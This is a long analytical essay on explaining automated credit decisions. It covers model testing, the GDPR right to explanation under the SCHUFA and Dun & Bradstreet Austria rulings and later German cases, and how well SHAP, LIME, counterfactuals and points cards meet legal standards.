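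Lending decisions are harder to test than drugs, because a drug trial records what happens to patients with and without the drug, while a bank learns who repays only among the people who get loans. Suppose a bank refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 5 percent of the other 6,000 default. The low default rate does not show how many of the 4,000 would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it meant to refuse. If it lent to 200 of them and 120 repaid, it could estimate that about 60 percent of its refusals were mistakes, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Without such an experiment, testing can show how often the model approves people who default, but not how often it refuses people who would have repaid.

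An excellent test result does not rebut an applicant's claim that her own case was decided wrongly. Suppose a model decides 9,500 of 10,000 cases correctly. In 100 of the files, a clerk has entered somebody else's missed payment, and 60 of those 100 decisions are wrong. An applicant who can prove that the missed payment in her file isn't hers has a 60 percent chance of having received a wrong decision. The bank could truthfully reply that its model is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but that is the error rate for all applicants, not for those with her evidence.

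The two sides also bear the risk differently. Páez points out that trusting a system means deciding to act on its output, which depends on a person's goals and resources as well as on the system's accuracy. The bank tests the model against its own goals, so it can accept one mistake in twenty if its other loans make up for the loss. The applicant has only one application, and correct decisions about other people don't make up for a mistake on hers. In medicine, by contrast, the patient and the doctor usually want the same result, so evidence that a treatment works on average is a good reason for the patient to accept it.

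Zerilli (2022) describes most research on explainable AI as an attempt to let interested parties assess whether an automated decision is justified. That doesn't always require a readable model. If an applicant disputes an entry in her file, the bank can show her the file, correct the entry and run the model again, even if the model is opaque. She needs more if the entries are right but she thinks the model uses one of them unreasonably, like the SCHUFA customer who asked what his flat had to do with his finances. He could ask because the criteria and their points were public, and he could not have learned from an accuracy figure that his home counted.

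### Do people explain their own decisions any better?

Long before banks had machine learning, they let loan officers decide who got credit without examining the mental processes behind those decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. People are biased too, and their stated reasons leave out the intuitions and hunches that influenced them. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

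Psychological research gives some support to the claim about overestimation. Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who noticed that judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. The researchers think people object more to unexplained algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations of algorithms, but of the kind people give one another, in terms of reasons. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone can explain a chess computer by its physics, by the design of its program, or by treating it as a rational agent that "wants" to protect its queen. Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think it is enough for justifying human decisions and should be enough for algorithms.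 For a model that predicts car accidents, it would mean citing factors such as the driver's age, experience and number of trips at night.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that an explanation from the intentional stance is sometimes not enough. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor sent a wrong angle reading to the software that stabilised the plane. The software pushed the nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. One could say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but that leaves out the most important fact, that the designers made the software depend on one sensor. Investigators needed to know about the design to understand the crash, and engineers needed to know about it to prevent another.

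Human actions sometimes need design explanations too. In Günther and Kasirzadeh's example, a neurological disorder, not a wish to insult, explains why a patient swears at strangers. But scientists know far less about how a brain produces decisions than engineers know about how they built a program, and a program is easier to change. Zerilli and colleagues accept that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. If more transparency is feasible for algorithms, that principle supports a higher standard for them. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that designers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is responsible for another person's brain.

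Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns models whose reasons nobody can put into words. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs that relies on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour of a pixel. This expression doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about dogs, so nobody can state the classifier's reason for finding a dog in the picture. A post-hoc method could offer an approximate reason, but nobody could check it against the real one. They conclude that only design explanations remain for such systems.

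This argument works better for photographs than for loan decisions, whose inputs people can name. Günther and Kasirzadeh also leave a problem unsolved. An explanation of a neural network's design would describe its layers, its training data and perhaps millions of weights, which may help an engineer find a fault but would not tell an applicant why the bank refused her. If neither reasons nor design can explain a particular decision, the case for a readable model becomes stronger.

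The double-standard argument also has little bearing on Rudin's proposal, because she compares opaque models with readable ones, not with people. Suppose a loan officer, a neural network and a scorecard all predict defaults equally well. Although the officer's hidden hunches may be a good reason not to prefer him to the network, they are no reason to prefer the network to the scorecard. The argument has more force where the only alternative to an opaque model is a person, as when a hospital has no accurate, readable model for interpreting scans.

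Human rationalisation does not excuse false reasons from a machine either. The US rule on refusal letters also covers decisions made by people, so a loan officer who refuses an applicant on a hunch and then cites her debt is giving a false reason too. The officer is hard to check because nobody can make him decide the same case again without remembering it. A bank can rerun its model on the same file a thousand times, changing one entry each time, so it has less excuse for sending a wrong reason when a model made the decision.

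## What counts as meaningful information about an automated decision under the GDPR?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations that make automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Unlike the US rule on refusal letters, which concerns credit, the GDPR covers many kinds of automated decisions, including those made in recruitment. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether people were entitled to the reasons for their own result or only to a general description of the system. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered the question in February 2025 in a dispute about a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

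### The provisions

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) quotes from four articles and one recital. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but create no rights by themselves.

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | An organisation collects data from the person | It must disclose that it makes automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic, the significance and the envisaged consequences |
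| Article 14(2)(g) | An organisation gets the data from somebody else | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks | The same |
| Article 22(1) | A purely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The person has a right not to be subject to it |
| Article 22(2) | The decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | The organisation may make the decision after all |
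| Article 22(3) | The organisation relies on the contract or on consent | The person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | As for Article 22 | The safeguards should include an explanation of the decision |

Suppose our applicant applies online to a German bank that leaves the decision to a model. Article 13 requires the bank to tell her about the model when it collects her details. If it refuses her, she can ask for information under Article 15. Both articles describe the required information in the same words, although the bank sends the first notice before there is any decision to explain. Article 22(3) does not list an explanation among its safeguards, and only recital 71 mentions one.

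### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi inferred from this wording that the right did not exist. The European Parliament's earlier draft had included an explanation among the safeguards in the article itself, but the final text left it out, which seemed deliberate to them. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 can only concern how a system works in general, because they require notice in advance. Article 15 repeats their wording, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future. They concluded that people had only a limited right to be informed about the system.

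Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and must let her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining one of its decisions. If a program always gives the same output for the same file, anyone who knows the program and the file can work out the decision.

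That last argument depends on how much the organisation discloses. The bank in the earlier example approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt reaches a set amount. If it publishes this rule, a refused applicant can work out how far she fell short, so the general description explains her refusal. If the bank says only that it "assesses income and debt using statistical methods", she learns nothing about her case.

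Wachter and colleagues thought the law allowed a bank to send someone a description that was no use to them, but Selbst and Powles thought the word "meaningful" ruled this out.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

A refused applicant may also struggle to get an explanation if one company calculates her score and another turns her down. The special duties in Articles 13 to 15 apply to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. The bank usually didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the probability. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a comment on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, compares the result to a game of ping-pong, with each company sending the customer back to the other.

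In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the data it used and their weights secret. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

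The Court reasoned mainly that a narrower reading would leave people without protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no special duty to explain, and the bank could not pass on information it did not have. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. An agency whose scores meet the test therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) to produce them lawfully.

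The judgment does not say how strongly a bank has to rely on a score, and the degree of reliance may differ between applicants at the same bank. Suppose a bank's scorecard awards up to 100 points, half of them for the credit agency's score, and requires 60 to pass. An applicant who gets no points for the agency's score can reach at most 50, so that score alone settles her refusal. Another applicant gets 40 points for it and only 10 for everything else. She is also refused, but it is hard to attribute her refusal to the agency's score.

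Companies may also use outside scores only some of the time. gesetzefinden.at (2026) reproduces an Austrian case about a mail-order company that checked a customer's credit in April 2019 before deciding whether he could pay by invoice or in instalments. A negative report from an agency in the company's own group or from an outside agency, or a low score from the company's internal system, could trigger an automatic refusal. The customer could not have told which of these had caused a refusal. The lower court took the view that the duty to explain existed only if Article 22 applied.

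### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice addressed what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough for payments of €10 a month.

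CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to say more because of a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand the score. The agency provided nothing further, and Vienna's city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

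The Vienna court that heard CK's next challenge noticed something worse than a lack of detail. The information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, although the assessment the agency had supplied to the phone company had led to her refusal. Either the agency had used two assessments or its explanation was false. The court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least:

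- the personal data that went into the factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

The Court began with the word "meaningful", which varies across the regulation's official languages. The Dutch text uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones for "important". In English and German, the word can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It also noted that instead of "logic", the Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish version a word for "principles".

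The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so an account that doesn't help them do this defeats the purpose of Article 22(3). It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. In paragraph 58, the Court describes this as an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain a specific result.

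The ruling settles most of the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The right covers the individual result as well as the system, and the Court, like them, derived it from the purpose of the rules. Wachter and colleagues were right that the list in Article 22(3) does not include it. The Court found it in Article 15 and used recital 71, which is not binding, to support that reading.

### What a sufficient explanation contains

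The Court held that sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the decision in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the organisation used and how, even if the calculations are complex (paragraph 61).

A short scorecard would probably meet this standard. The Court objected to a "complex mathematical formula", and a table that shows an applicant's points beside the pass mark is a formula that most people can read. The bank could send her the rows with her entries filled in. A bank that uses a neural network can't do this, so it has to write a short summary that accurately describes the procedure it applied. The Court did not explain how much such a summary may leave out.

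In paragraph 62, the Court says that in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the agency to state how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. To take an invented example, Dun & Bradstreet might tell her that the same assessment would have accepted her at 45 instead of 25, or at an address in another district. The Court presented such a statement as one possibility among others and left the decision to the Vienna judges.

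Because the information is meant to let people contest a decision, the most useful part may be about something they cannot change. Counterfactual software usually leaves such factors out. If CK's age or address had counted against her, she would need to know that to argue that the agency should not have used it.

A counterfactual can also omit factors that affected the decision, so it does not cover everything in paragraph 61. If the bank tells our applicant only how much less debt she needed, she will not learn that it also used a missed payment, which might be somebody else's. The bank could avoid this by also listing the data it used.

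### Can she check that the explanation is true?

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the agency had really based its decision on that information. Otherwise, the court reasoned, any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless. To make the check possible, its expert had proposed that the agency provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's.

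The Court of Justice did not directly answer this. In paragraph 63, it treats accuracy as a question about the personal data. CK is entitled to check that her data are correct, but that right comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their data, and not from point (h). Checking the data is different from checking the explanation, because the bank's record of our applicant's debt may be accurate even if debt played no part in her refusal.

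The Court did help with CK's own problem. If the agency had never sent her the profile it prepared for the phone company, she could demand it, because the right of access also covers personal data that a company generates itself. The agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her. This helps someone who has noticed a contradiction more than someone whose explanation is false but consistent with everything else she has seen.

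Even the expert's list would not reveal every false explanation. It could show that an explanation left out an important factor, for example if two people with identical data on every factor the agency had named received different scores. But it would not show that the bank had cited a late fee instead of the missed payment, because the two always occur together among its real applicants. To detect that, someone would have to run the model on an altered file with a late fee but no missed payment.

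A data protection authority could test whether an explanation is true. Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR entitles authorities to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, and they have professional duties of secrecy. The words "actually applied" also imply that an organisation breaches its duty if it gives a false explanation. But the Court did not say whether an authority must test an explanation when someone doubts it, or who has to prove that it is false. An applicant who receives a plausible explanation may therefore be entitled to a true one but have no practical way to check whether it is.

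### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's other defence was secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held in paragraph 75 that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the conflict between access and secrecy requires a judgement in each case and a member state cannot settle it in advance.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information. A court might therefore let an agency keep its exact coefficients secret but require it to say which factors counted most, or it might order full disclosure.

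The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority should check the accuracy of the information while it had the file. In its answer, the Court mentioned only the weighing of interests. An authority that already has the formula and the applicant's data could easily recalculate her score, so this would be an obvious time to test the explanation too.

### The German rulings of October 2026

German courts had long accepted SCHUFA's claim to secrecy. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated the score formula and the weights as trade secrets. As a result, according to Blasek (2025), people typically received a lot of general information and a rough idea of the method, such as the words "logistic regression", but did not learn which items counted or how much. The conference slides give one person's base score, the figure SCHUFA calculated for consumers themselves,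 as 99.62 percent. Businesses saw other numbers for the same person, including 9955 for banks and 9988 for online retailers.

Four people who received such answers in 2023 sued. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that each letter had a table of the scores sent to businesses over the past year, with the estimated probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, including past defaults, recent credit applications, current use of credit and length of credit history. The letters did not show how SCHUFA had arrived at the ratings or combined them. A consumer might learn that her use of credit rated badly without knowing how much this had affected her score.

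The higher regional court in Dresden ruled for the four claimants in October 2025 and ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the main criteria. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set those rulings aside (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25) and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not established that anyone had relied on the scores. Under the EU Court of Justice's 2023 test, the special right to an explanation exists only if a score was decisive for a contract and the person suffered a significant disadvantage.

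This counted as a win for SCHUFA, which welcomed the decision, but the reasoning contains two points that help consumers.

A refused customer normally can't see how the bank made its decision, so it is hard for her to prove that a credit score was decisive. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg nevertheless put the whole burden of proof on the customer, reasoning that the agency did not have to help because it could not see into the bank's processes either. The Federal Court of Justice also starts from the rule that claimants must prove their case, but dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) quotes it as granting them "considerable" relief. A claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an unfavourable decision followed at around the same time. Judges then presume that the score was decisive. Rijo reports that the court named six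 higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers.

Suppose SCHUFA sends our applicant's score to a bank on 3 March and the bank refuses her on 5 March. She no longer needs the bank's internal records. SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) notes, and might do so by showing that the bank refused her because she had no income. It would have to get that evidence from the bank, which is easier for SCHUFA than for her because the bank is its customer.

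Rijo reports that the court, in its written reasons, rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against one another. Rijo and Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) both report that the 2023 letters would not have been enough. The ruling does not necessarily oblige SCHUFA to hand over its formula, because the court rejected only a blanket refusal and a court could still protect particular details.

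Rijo adds that the judges doubted whether the right covers the base score. Their doubt follows from the test, because no bank relies on a score that only the consumer sees. Oddly, SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score that people know best. The court also found two of the claimants' requests too vague, so the claimants have to rewrite them.

Some German judges had gone further. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court held that the explanation must cover which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets did not justify withholding this. It ordered SCHUFA to tell a woman what score she would have had without each item of data. Those differences would show exactly what each item contributed if the formula simply adds up points, but otherwise they share the weaknesses of the removal tests described earlier. Items can act together, and the agency must choose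 a replacement for a missing one.

### Explanations only after a refusal

Critics of the October rulings object mainly to the requirement that a person first suffer a disadvantage. Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, said in the Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that this requirement gradually erodes the right of access. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts") praises the new rule on proof but argues that the court has ended preventive scrutiny of scoring systems. People who want to know how SCHUFA rates them must wait until they are refused a loan or a flat.

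The text of the GDPR gives the court some support. Articles 13 to 15 require information about the logic "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22, so they encourage organisations to explain other scores but do not clearly oblige them to. But the critics have a point about the consequences. An applicant who finds an error only after a refusal may have lost the flat, when she could have had the error corrected before applying and got the loan. People have a right to see their stored data even without a refusal, but this shows them only the entries, not how much each one counts.

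In Germany this gap should soon matter less. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that a national law in force from 20 November 2026 requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage. SCHUFA also publishes the points for its new score and plans to abolish the old scores by the end of 2028. The October rulings will matter longest for other companies' scores and for people in the same position as the four claimants, whose cases the Dresden court must now decide again.

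### Fines and the proposal to change Article 22

Individuals can enforce these rules themselves, and data protection authorities can fine organisations up to 4 percent of their worldwide annual turnover for infringing people's rights under the GDPR. These fines can be large, such as the Dutch fine of €825 million against Uber in August 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The current article begins with a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions and then lists exceptions. The proposed version would instead state the conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Customers could then no longer argue, as they can now, that a bank with loan officers doesn't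 need a model to decide.

The existing wording applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council adopt a new one. The proposed change would make it easier to justify automated refusals, but it would probably not remove the duty to explain them. A bank that relied on the wider contract exception would still be making a decision under Article 22, so it would still have to tell the applicant what procedure and principles it had applied.

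## Would a surrogate explanation satisfy the law?

The Court of Justice requires a company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, but it did not say which explanation methods meet that standard. Whether a post-hoc explanation is good enough depends on the method and on how the company uses it.

The bank in our example refuses anyone with 50 or more risk points, and our applicant has 67. Her file also records the late fee, which always accompanies a missed payment but which the model does not use. Suppose the bank keeps its model secret and considers four ways of explaining the refusal: SHAP values, LIME coefficients, a counterfactual and a points card.

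### Four answers to one refusal

For the SHAP list, suppose the average applicant has 9 points for missed payments, 12 for debt and 1 for credit cards. The values then depend on how the software fills in missing entries:

| Entry in her file | Points in the bank's model | SHAP value, independent filling | SHAP value, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 45 | 36 | 18 |
| Late fee | 0 | 0 | 18 |
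| Debt | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Several credit cards | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 67 | 45 | 45 |

With independent filling, the bank names only the three entries that the model used, so the applicant learns which of her data counted but less about how they counted. Without her debt, she would have scored 47 points instead of 67 and received the loan. But the explanation gives debt a value of only 8, because it measures her debt against the average applicant's. She may subtract 8 from 67, get 59, and wrongly conclude that she would have been refused even without the debt.

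With conditional filling, the bank would blame the late fee as much as the missed payment. That is hard to reconcile with "actually applied", because the model did not apply the late fee to anyone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice wants an agency whose score was decisive to explain how it weighed its ratings against one another. Even in the better list, SHAP values are weights only relative to a reference group, and no court has said which group a company must use.

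LIME would do reasonably well on this model. It fills in each entry of its artificial applicants independently, so the late fee would get a coefficient near zero. But a bank whose model just adds up points does not need LIME. On the complicated models people use it for, LIME's formula often fits poorly, and its coefficients then describe a formula that nobody used to decide the application. Legal scholars have made the same objection. According to a review on Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Babic and Cohen treat such explanations as approximations produced afterwards rather than true accounts of what the system did.

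The bank could reply that the law allows simplification. The Court endorsed guidelines under which companies should find "simple ways" to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and it rejected a description of every step. A LIME explanation might therefore satisfy the law if it included the right factors and the bank did not present its coefficients as the model's own weights. The Court did not say how far a simplified explanation may differ from the model and still describe the procedure applied.

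A counterfactual has the best support in the judgment, because the Court said a national court could accept an account of how much different data would have changed the result. If each €1,000 of debt adds one point, up to 20, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant, who owes €20,000, that it would have approved her with debts of €2,000. But this explanation would leave out the missed payment, which contributed 45 of her 67 points.

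The letter therefore fits poorly with the Court's other requirement, that she can understand which of her data the bank used. One way to reconcile the two passages is to require a statement for every item of data the model took into account. The regional court in Bayreuth came close to requiring this in its order against SCHUFA. The Court of Justice has not said whether one counterfactual is enough, or who chooses it.

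A points card would show the applicant her three entries, the points for each and the limit of 50. This is close to the list the Vienna court's expert drew up, though the Court did not adopt that list as a minimum. A three-row card is hardly the complex formula the Court warned against, but nobody has decided how long a card can become before it counts as such a formula.

The card meets the standard only if the bank used it to make the decision. A bank that decides with a neural network could fit a card that imitates the network and send the applicant that card. She could check the addition and find it correct, but she still wouldn't know whether those rows were the reason for her refusal.

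### The bank chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the law relies on explanations in the situations where post-hoc methods are least suitable. In cooperative contexts, such as when engineers debug their own model or a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most informative explanation they can get. In an adversarial context, such as a refused loan, the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an interest in giving one that she can't dispute.

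The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice can change the reasons without looking improper. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one income model's prediction for one person and got four visibly different charts. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. All of them would be true, so a bank could send whichever was least embarrassing.

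Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single input, while a random forest with similarly low error had none. Some of these differences are correct, because the models work differently. But the bank chooses the model, so it has some control over what its explanations contain.

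The recipient has almost no way to check the explanation. In another test on the breast cancer data, the SHAP charts of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. Bordt and colleagues add that people normally come to trust someone's explanations through repeated dealings, in which a liar would eventually lose their trust. A refusal letter is usually a single exchange. Companies can also deliberately manipulate post-hoc explanations, but the argument does not depend on bad faith, because even a bank that follows ordinary practice has to choose an explanation.

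Bordt and colleagues go further and claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. This is persuasive about rankings, since the order of two reasons can depend on the comparison group. But a reason can still be false. The bank's model does not use the late fee as an input, so the late fee is a false reason whichever comparison group is chosen.

They also think explanations become redundant once an examiner can run the model, because the examiner can then test directly for faults such as unequal treatment of different groups. This is good advice for an audit, but an individual complaint is different because the GDPR entitles the applicant to an explanation of her own result. To check whether that explanation is true, a data protection authority would have to run the model and compare the results with the letter. The 2025 judgment, which came after Bordt and colleagues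 wrote, makes that comparison more important.

### Why a true explanation may not show that the decision was wrong

The Court tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what a person would have to show to get a bank's decision reversed under the bank's own standards. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay makes a mistake if it refuses someone who would have repaid. It also makes a more limited kind of mistake if it refuses someone whose true probability of repaying, given what is in her file, is above the bank's threshold.

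Defenders of explanation methods usually suppose that she can find such mistakes by comparing the explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on three methods, and assume that her common sense is right:

- A counterfactual might reveal that a nearly identical applicant would have been approved, although two such similar people should get the same decision.
- LIME might give the size of the loan a positive coefficient, so that asking for more money appears to improve her chances.
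- An anchor might present a rule as almost enough for a refusal, although people who satisfy it ought to be approved.

They prove that, under certain conditions, each conflict shows that the model is wrong about someone close to her in the data. None of them shows that it is wrong about her; in the first case, for example, the mistake may be the other applicant's approval. The second conflict is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that a predicted probability is off somewhere nearby, which may not change any decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so a bank could accept the proof and still stand by its refusal.

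They propose three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. One is evidence that an entry in an applicant's file is false and that the model would have approved her with the correct one. Another is relevant information the model never considered, such as a student's dated drafts when software has accused her of cheating.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models on the same records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 65 of them would refuse her while 35 would accept her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her. The bank could answer this objection only by giving a good reason to prefer its own model to the others. A points card would not reveal this problem either.

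These theorems don't show that SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals breach the GDPR, which requires an explanation of the decision, not proof that the decision was mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues also accept the decision maker's own standards, so the theorems don't cover the common case where an applicant objects to those standards. For example, if a bank's explanation shows that it counted a loan applicant's address, she can argue that it had no right to, whether or not she would have repaid the loan.

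In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from contestability, which helps her overturn the decision she has. Counterfactuals suit recourse, but Huang and Grote consider them an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try out alternatives, and to see the data used about them.

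This would help our applicant. She could delete the missed payment, see her total fall from 67 to 22, and take the result to the bank with proof that the missed payment wasn't hers. She could also delete the late fee and see that nothing changed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence they describe. The applicant does have the right to see her data and have errors corrected, but the Court spoke only of a company telling her how different data would affect the result, not of letting her experiment.

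### "Regulatory fiction"

Others think that even accurate technical explanations can fail to help the people who receive them. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls such explanations "regulatory fiction" when they formally comply with transparency rules. Developers designed the methods to improve their models, and he cites studies in which lawyers shown the output of LIME, SHAP and similar tools were unsure what to make of it. A model's general weights can also mislead. For example, a bank might truthfully state that income accounts for half of its model's decisions when credit history decided a particular applicant's case.

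Górski cites a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam court of appeal and one by Austria's Federal Administrative Court, both of which required only the weights that apply across all cases. The Court of Justice has since held that the right covers the result in the person's own case, so a company can no longer safely rely on those rulings.

Górski would have companies justify their decisions instead. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and the reasons they give for it. A judge isn't expected to describe her state of mind while deciding, but she must set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them. If she relies on an expert, she can't simply report that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank relying on a credit score owes the customer the same sort of reasoning.

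His proposal would help the SCHUFA customer who asked what his flat had to do with his finances, since the bank would have to defend using it. But a bank could write a convincing justification that has little to do with why its model refused someone. A judge's written reasons have some force because an appeal court can overturn a judgment that they don't support. Unless banks faced a similar consequence, their justifications could be plausible without being faithful to the model. Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to limit errors. Since explanation methods only approximate the model, the applicant would receive a paraphrase of that approximation.

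*Lost in Translation*, a law article by Wasserman-Rozen and Gilad-Bachrach, examines what giving reasons achieves for the person affected, the decision maker and the wider system, and concludes that explainable AI does not fulfil the purposes behind the right to an explanation. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including product liability and company directors' duties. But according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, a newer systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most of the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

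### Credit, AI and lending rules compared

The GDPR is not the only law that gives a refused applicant a right to reasons. The other rules apply in different circumstances and ask for different things:

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
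| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk AI system, with effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the system in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
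| US lending rule | A lender refuses credit | The principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors considered or scored |

The new Consumer Credit Directive closes a gap in the GDPR. If a loan officer really considers the model's output before deciding, the decision is no longer purely automated and the GDPR's special right may not apply. The directive requires only that automated processing was involved. It also lets the applicant ask for human intervention, give her view and request a review of the decision. According to SmarterArticles, member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

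The directive also restricts what a lender may consider. Górski quotes Article 18(3), which requires relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An explanation that left out an input could therefore hide a breach of this rule as well as a mistake. But the directive's term "logic" is as vague as the GDPR's, and Górski expects courts to interpret it with the GDPR's similar wording in mind. If they do, they would apply much the same test to the four answers above.

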